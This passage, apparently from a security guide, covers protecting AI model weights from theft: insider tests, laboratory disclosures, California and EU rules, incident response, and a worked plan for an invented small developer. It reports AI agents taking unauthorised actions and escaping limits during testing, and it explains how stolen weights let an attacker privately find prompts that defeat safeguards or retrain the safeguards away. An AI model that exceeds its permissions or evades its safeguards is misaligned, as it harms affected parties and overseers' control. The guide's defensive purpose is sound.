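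Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that about 90% of the organisations in decoy trials run by Britain's NCSC preferred not to advertise that they used them, although there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know decoys are in use. A developer could get the benefits of both secrecy and publicity by announcing that it uses decoys but keeping their locations secret. An untouched decoy is weak evidence that nobody has broken in, and ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* warns that decoys can create a false sense of security.

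A firm can test its controls on staff by rehearsing an insider theft. A trusted employee with ordinary access tries to take out a large file of random data, and the security team measures how much leaves before anyone notices. If data leaves at 1 megabit per second and nobody notices for three days, the employee takes out 32 gigabytes, nearly the size of a 70-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight. The firm can then repeat the exercise with two employees working together to test two-person approval.

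This kind of test can't show whether a real employee would give in to a bribe or a threat. A firm could send someone to offer fake bribes, but employees who found out might stop reporting real approaches, and that harm would outweigh what the firm learned.

Discussion exercises are cheaper. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that goes wrong. The exercise won't show whether the technical controls work, but a small team may discover that nobody can shut down the API when one particular person is away.

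### What laboratories say about their own security

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data. The policy behind them called for sample audits and independent tests by expert red teams, and the company expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal gangs and most other attackers, but did not claim it could stop state operations aimed specifically at the company, sophisticated insiders or insiders recruited by a state.

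OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it protects its weights with access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, and that it runs an insider-risk programme. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for regular outside audits of these controls. xAI said in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind's framework sets security targets, but outsiders can't tell from them what Google has achieved. These accounts are consistent with Thiergart's informal estimate that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3 in 2025.

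Outsiders have publicly checked little of this protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and mainly studied what models can do. It counts among the first real audits in the field a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but that review covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own model, not whether a spy could take the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. Both companies hold common security certificates such as ISO 27001, which cover general security management and don't show whether anyone tried to reach the weights. No public assessment appears to confirm that any frontier laboratory has reached a particular RAND level.

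The best outside evidence of how well protection works may come from developers' accidents. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or tests. About half affected an outside party. The cases suggest that limits on outgoing connections failed at several of the best-funded developers. They don't show that any weights left the developers' systems, because a test machine often only sends queries to a model running elsewhere.

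### Legal duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 16 times the number needed to train a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

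The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would usually not have to report that a spy had copied its model.

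The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering a quiet theft. According to ASIS International's summary, the code requires protections including multi-factor authentication and limits on shared accounts. It also gives developers five days to report a serious security breach involving a model, and lists the exfiltration of weights as an example.

The European Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and first used them at the end of that month, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers reduce risks "to prevent humans or AI from stealing the model" (translated from French), according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside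 evaluators. It sent the security questions only to some developers because it had already been in close contact with others. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by early November the companies had replied and the Commission was still studying their answers. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their escaped agents. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The reporting duty is therefore only as effective as the developers' own monitoring, and some developers didn't know what their agents were doing.

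The Commission can evaluate a model itself, order changes or restrict its availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. Few small developers will receive such a request, but a firm that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it believes the model's provider is breaking the rules, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

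RAND studied how governments enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and listed verification among the elements that make such rules work. California mostly relies on what developers publish, and the Commission has so far relied on written answers. Neither has announced sending skilled attackers to test a developer's defences. The NSA guidance required by section 6601 won't fill that gap, since it is only advice.

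### Cutting the connection

NIST's general guide to security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), treats much of the response as work to do beforehand. Saul (2026), who leads a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers after break-ins, suggests listing every key and account that programs use, and drawing up a decision tree that shows which systems the firm can isolate without stopping its service, and the consequences of doing nothing. A small firm can adapt ready-made plans, such as the samples for poisoned training data and prompt injection in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026).

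The most urgent step in a suspected theft of weights is to block outgoing traffic from the affected machines. The machines should stay switched on, because their memory may hold evidence that disappears when the power goes off. Staff should discuss the incident by phone or through new accounts, since the intruder may be reading the company's email.

Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder to learn who they are and what else they control. This is reasonable if the intruder is copying a decoy. If the file is real, the intruder could take the rest of the model while investigators watch, so the firm should cut the connection even though this warns the intruder. The firm should authorise at least two people in advance to cut the connection without further approval.

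Disconnecting one machine may not stop a hijacked AI agent because the agent can act through several connected services. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents therefore discussed revoking the agent's access rights everywhere at once, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 cover incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Developers should limit agents to approved addresses, guard against copying of the weights, and watch for any channel through which an agent could run a model unmonitored. According to The Vanguard USA, they should also have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or are tampered with. They should automatically stop the affected agents,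 pause similar ones, and restart only after checking that the address list and the shutdown mechanism work. After meeting any legal duty to report, including to CISA, they can voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's centre about incidents and near-misses. National Law Review points out that the practices' definition of an incident excludes agents that follow an attacker's injected instructions. It also excludes theft by a human spy. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering adding a separate part on attacks on AI systems to its general guide.

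### Saving the records and finding out what left

The firm should next stop deleting logs automatically and copy them to storage that none of the affected accounts can change. On the same day, it should ask its cloud provider and other suppliers to keep their logs. For each copy, someone should record a checksum, the time and who handled it, because a court may want proof that nobody altered the evidence.

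It is sensible for even a small firm to keep access records for at least a year, because warnings of a breach can come late. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a system there. A victim that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save the oldest relevant ones. A firm that writes a million 500-byte log entries a day produces about 180 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

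To establish what, if anything, was taken, investigators can compare the key server's record of who decrypted the weights, the storage system's record of who read them, and the amount of data that left the network. The amount of outgoing data sets an upper limit on what could have been stolen over the network. For example, 40 gigabytes of unexplained traffic would be enough for a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight model.

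Small daily transfers are much harder to detect. Suppose a service normally sends 500 gigabytes a day, and this varies by 25 gigabytes. A thief who takes 5 gigabytes a day stays within that variation and has a 4-bit copy within a week. Network totals also don't include data that someone carried out of the building on a disk. If the investigators can't rule out a copy, the firm should plan as if one exists.

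An intruder who could read the weights may also have been able to change them. *AI Integrity* recommends keeping signed records of every saved version of a model, together with its training data, settings and test results. Investigators can then check whether the version in use matches its record, and restore an earlier version if it doesn't.

### Changing the keys

If the firm changes its keys while the intruder is still inside, the intruder may steal the new ones. The firm should therefore isolate the affected machines before creating new keys on clean ones. It should start with administrators' accounts, because whoever controls those can read or replace everything else. If someone is already misusing a key, the firm should revoke it immediately and replace it later.

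The firm should then encrypt the weights again with a new key. If the thief took only the encrypted file, the firm should destroy every copy of the old key once it no longer needs that key, so that nobody can steal a copy later and open the file. If the intruder could have used the keys that sign the firm's software and models, the firm should replace those keys and tell customers to stop trusting the old signatures.

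### Whom to tell

A firm doesn't need proof of theft before it contacts the authorities, who may be able to connect its case with others. The table lists the main ways to contact them.

| What the firm suspects | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in or theft of trade secrets | The nearest FBI field office or the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center; CISA for technical help | The NCSC, and the police through the Report Fraud service or Police Scotland |
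| A foreign service has approached or recruited an employee | The FBI field office | MI5 |
| Loss of personal data | State authorities and the people affected, under state laws | The Information Commissioner's Office, generally within 72 hours |
| Loss of protected defence information | The Defense Department, within 72 hours under the usual contract terms | The Ministry of Defence, as the contract requires |

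In Britain, the National Security Act 2023 made obtaining a trade secret for a foreign power a separate crime, and the maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. A theft of model weights can therefore be a police matter even if no customer lost any data.

The firm also has to warn its cloud provider, anyone else who holds a copy of the model, and customers whose data may have been taken. Participants in the NIST workshop called for clearer contract terms on these warnings. A small firm could ask each supplier to report a suspected breach within a day, and should expect larger customers to ask the same of it.

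The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formally reporting to an authority from continually sharing knowledge with other developers. A victim should do both, because the attacker's internet addresses and methods may help another laboratory find the same intruder. The victim can share these without revealing which of its own defences failed.

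### Dealing with a copy that nobody can recall

If the thief is a foreign intelligence service, a court order won't recover the weights, but the developer can still make the stolen copy less useful. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to check widely used programs and report any flaws to the programs' makers before the thief exploits them. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no comparable fix, and the developer should tell the government exactly what the model can do.

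The theft also makes the developer's own service easier to attack. *AI Security Priorities* notes that many safeguards are in the weights, so the thief can study them. He can try millions of prompts in private until some defeat the safeguards, then use those prompts on the public service without the developer having seen the failed attempts. He can also retrain his copy to remove the safeguards. The developer should therefore strengthen the filters around its model and replace the model sooner than planned.

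The developer could also publish the weights, so that defenders have the same model as the thief. Publishing a harmless model would do little damage beyond lost sales, but publishing a dangerous one would give criminals an ability that only one state had stolen until then.

A stolen copy may also appear publicly, on a download site or behind a cheap API. Hidden marks in the weights can help identify it, as can unusual questions that only the stolen model answers in a particular way. Legal notices can get copies removed from ordinary websites, but someone will probably have downloaded them by then.

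Keeping a theft secret is easiest to justify in the first days, when an announcement could reveal to the thief how much the investigators know. Later, secrecy mostly protects the developer's reputation and leaves customers and other laboratories unwarned. When the developer does go public, it should say what was taken, how sure it is and what customers need to do. It rarely has the evidence to name the state responsible and can leave that to the government.

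## A first-year security plan for a small developer, worked through

A small developer can't test, repair and rehearse everything in its first year, so it has to prioritize. Alder, an invented company with invented costs, has 40 employees, two of whom work on security. It takes an open base model with 70 billion weights, trains it further on rented cloud machines, and sells the result to insurers through an API. The model reads insurance claims and has no dangerous abilities. Alder therefore aims for SL2, plus the SL3 measures against dishonest employees that it can afford.

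### What two people can do in a year

Two security staff are more than most firms of this size have. British organisations with fewer than 50 employees typically employ no security or IT professional, according to DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*.

The best budget figures come from a survey of American security executives by the research firm IANS. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that companies with revenue of $100 million or less spend about $1 million a year on security, though a firm of 40 people may earn far less than $100 million. Staff take up about 37% of budgets and software 35%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*. At that share, a $1 million budget would pay for two people at $185,000 each.

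*IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget*, by the consultancy Avasant, reports that small organisations spend 6.3% of their IT operating budget on security. Alder spends $8 million a year on IT, so by this benchmark it would spend about $500,000 on security. This is only a rough guide, because most of Alder's IT bill is for chips, and renting more of them doesn't create more accounts to protect.

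Alder settles on a budget of $600,000. It spends $400,000 on its two security staff, $70,000 on outside testers, $60,000 on a monitoring service and $20,000 on legal advice. The remaining $50,000 is for login keys, log storage and unexpected costs.

Time limits this plan more than money does. Two people who each work 46 weeks have 92 person-weeks a year. Alerts, new accounts and customers' security questionnaires take 36 of them, which leaves 56 for the plan, or 14 a quarter. In IANS's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (2026), 52% of security chiefs said their job was no longer fully manageable, particularly in smaller organisations.

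*Cost-Benefit Approach to Optimizing Security Precaution Adoption* proposes keeping the measures whose benefit most exceeds their cost, based on rankings by six experts. Alder can avoid doing its own ranking by starting with CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), which rate each measure by cost, impact and ease. *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, CISA's question-and-answer page about the first edition, says the agency chose measures even small organisations can afford.

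Ratings like these can still produce the wrong order. Listing the copies of the weights might get a low score because it stops no attacker by itself, but Alder can't protect copies it doesn't know about.

### What to leave to the cloud provider

NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) warns that customers often assume their cloud provider protects more than it does. A provider's systems carry out a customer's instructions without anyone checking them, so if an Alder administrator accidentally sets the weights to public, the systems will publish them. The provider isn't responsible for noticing that someone has exploited the mistake. According to the NSA, many cloud breaches begin with customers' wrong settings.

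The exact division of work depends on the contract. CoreWeave and Verda, two companies that rent out AI chips, each have a *Shared Responsibility Model*. CoreWeave's leaves the operating system and firewall settings on virtual servers to the customer. Verda's also leaves backups and disaster recovery to the customer.

| Job | Cloud provider | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and hardware | Runs and guards them | Reads independent audit reports |
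| Separation from other customers | Maintains it | Asks how the provider clears chip memory between jobs |
| Operating system and firewall | Supplies the machine | Installs updates and sets the rules |
| Encryption keys | Supplies secure storage | Decides who can use them |
| Backups | Supplies storage | Makes them and tests that they work |
| Break-ins through Alder's accounts | Supplies logs | Looks for them |
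| Access rights, departures and account checks | Applies Alder's settings | Makes every decision |

Alder can't delegate the work in the last row, because only Alder knows when an engineer has resigned or moved to another project. The provider sees only a valid login. The office manager should therefore tell the security staff about every resignation the same day, and each team leader should check the team's list of accounts once a month.

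For email and other ordinary office software, Alder should buy hosted services, whose providers also maintain the operating system and the application. This leaves its staff more time to secure the machines that hold the weights.

### January to March: count the copies and secure the logins

Alder's cloud security engineer searches all storage for large files, whatever they are named. Alder's 24 engineers each spend half a day listing the weights, code and keys on their own machines. The security manager gives all 40 employees hardware login keys and removes any access that nobody can justify. The security manager and the cloud security engineer also turn on access logging and keep the logs for a year.

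Alder secures logins this early because phishing is by far the most common attack. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that phishing had affected 38% of British businesses in the previous year, and that only 47% used two-factor authentication. Confidential computing would take Alder much more time and wouldn't stop an attacker who logs in as an engineer. Logging is urgent because Alder can't go back and record activity from a month it didn't log.

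At this stage the engineer also does two quick jobs, stopping the API from returning token probabilities and checking the base model against its publisher's signature. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking a model's origin before testing its behaviour, because tests can't establish which model a firm has received.

The quarter's work takes 13 person-weeks from the security staff and four from everyone else. To check the count, the security manager hides three dummy weight files under misleading names. The count is reliable enough if the engineer's search finds all three. The logins are ready when a correct password fails without a hardware key and former employees' accounts no longer work.

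### April to June: move the weights and the research code

Alder now moves the weights into a separate cloud account, keeps their encryption keys with another provider, and requires two people to approve each copy. The head of research restricts access to the training code, data and meeting notes to the project team. A named person also approves each new model before customers can use it, as NIST's draft on AI data centres recommends, according to Mondaq.

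This work comes before the API because a thief with the weights or the training method gets much more than someone who copies the model's answers. It couldn't come earlier, because Alder first had to find out what to move.

The research machines also get a daily quota of two gigabytes of outgoing data. The connection closes when they reach it and stays closed until someone reopens it. A thief who stayed just below the quota would need about 18 days to take a 4-bit copy of the model. An automatic cut-off suits Alder better than an alarm because two people can't watch a screen around the clock. The API servers can't use such a low quota because they have to send responses to customers.

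The security staff need all 14 of their weeks, and the engineers spend 12 weeks rewriting their tools. The move is complete when a new search finds weights only in the approved account, an attempt to copy them with only one approval fails, and the researchers have worked for two weeks without asking for a private copy.

### July to September: the API, suppliers and software agents

The API team sets usage limits for each paying organisation and starts linking accounts that behave alike. The security manager and a lawyer ask every supplier with access to Alder's systems to report breaches within a day. DSIT and the Home Office found that only 22% of small British businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers.

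Alder also hires an outside monitoring service, which can read the logs but can't open the weights or change settings. The new edition of CISA's performance goals includes one on outside providers with deep access to a firm's systems, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*.

The engineers limit what each AI agent can access, and they repeat their safety tests on the adapted model. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that further training can weaken a model's built-in safeguards without making it worse at its intended task, so normal performance doesn't show that the safeguards still work.

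This takes 12 weeks of work from security staff and eight from other staff. Alder can test its account linking by opening ten accounts with one payment card. The system should group them within a day. The supplier work is finished when every supplier has either accepted the reporting rule or lost its access.

### October to December: test, then repair

Alder gives outside testers an engineer's laptop and has them try to steal a dummy copy of the weights and a dummy training method. It can also have them attack its own part of the cloud if the provider's terms allow it, but the NSA notes that customers usually can't test the provider's underlying systems.

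The testers finish within three weeks, so that Alder has the rest of the quarter for repairs. Testing in January would have cost the same $70,000 and mostly revealed problems that Alder could find by itself. The security staff also restore the model from a backup and rehearse their response to a theft while one of them is on holiday. Only a quarter of British businesses have a formal plan for responding to incidents.

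The work takes 13 weeks of security time and seven weeks of other people's time. It is done when the testers have repeated every attack that originally succeeded and each one has failed, and when someone can disconnect the research machines within an hour despite the absence.

Over the year, the plan uses 52 of the 56 available weeks of security staff time and 31 weeks from the other 38 employees, less than 2% of their working time. If a security employee is ill for more than a month, Alder should postpone the account linking, not the checks on logins and departures.

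### A free document for each step

CISA (2024) and the NSA publish five short, free sheets on cloud security, including one on accounts and one on encryption keys. The other documents in the table are also free.

| Quarter | Step | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logins, updates and basic settings | CISA's performance goals |
| 1 | Cloud accounts and keys | The cloud sheets from CISA and the NSA |
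| 1 | Checking the base model and data | The *AI Data Security* sheet |
| 2 | Protecting the weights | The guide by Hodgson and colleagues |
| 2 | Protecting research code | The ISL2 measures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
| 3 | Limiting copying through the API | The September 2026 advisory on distillation |
| 3 | Connecting agents to tools | The NSA's sheet on the Model Context Protocol |
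| 4 | Planning for incidents | The Coalition for Secure AI's sample plans |

### Two common mistakes

If Alder had spent January installing an expensive monitoring product on the two servers it knew about, it would have missed a third copy of the weights on an old research machine. The storage bill wouldn't have revealed the copy either, because storing 140 gigabytes at two cents per gigabyte costs less than $3 a month. Buying such a product is still tempting. IANS's researchers say vendors are flooding security teams with tools, and software's share of security budgets rose from 29% to 35% in a year.

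The main symptom is that the product shows no problems, but two engineers disagree about how many copies exist. Another is a growing number of alerts about machines that nobody can identify. Alder should then stop the installation until it has done the count.

A firm can also guard its weights while leaving its research code poorly protected. For example, copying the weights might take two approvals, but a new salesperson can download the training code on her first day, or the company's coding assistant will explain the training method to anyone who asks.

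For Alder, this mistake could be worse than losing the weights. Its base model is public, so a thief with the training code and data could rebuild the product by repeating only the further training, then use the same method on a better base model next year. Protecting only the code isn't enough either, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

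### Which attackers the plan should stop

By the end of the year, Alder should be able to stop amateurs (OC1) and most professionals looking for an easy target (OC2). A criminal gang or a dishonest employee would find theft much harder, but Alder will have only part of SL3 in place and can't claim to stop them.

The plan won't stop a state operation aimed at Alder (OC4 or OC5). A state could use a zero-day, bribe a technician at the cloud provider or recruit one of the people who approve copies. The plan may still stop a state's simpler attacks, because the hackers described in the October 2026 advisory on Integrity Technology Group relied on free tools and known flaws.

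A patient rival could also still copy Alder's model through the API. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy. A well-hidden backdoor in the base model could pass every check in the plan. An engineer who leaves will still remember how the training works.

### When to ask for help

Alder should ask for help as soon as it has a specific reason to expect a state to target it. If the reason is Alder's own plan, such as training a dangerous model, Alder should find a better-protected partner before starting.

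Before taking on defence work, Alder can write to the NSA's separate contact address for defence contractors. If a foreign service approaches an employee, or the FBI warns of an intrusion, Alder should contact the FBI the same day.

Help with the strongest protection takes longer to arrange. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some ISL4 and ISL5 measures may be impossible without government support.

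Alder can get more basic help even if it has seen no sign of a state attacker. CISA (2024) offers a 38-question assessment, based on the first edition of its goals, that a firm can complete alone or with a CISA partner. Alder could do this in its first month.
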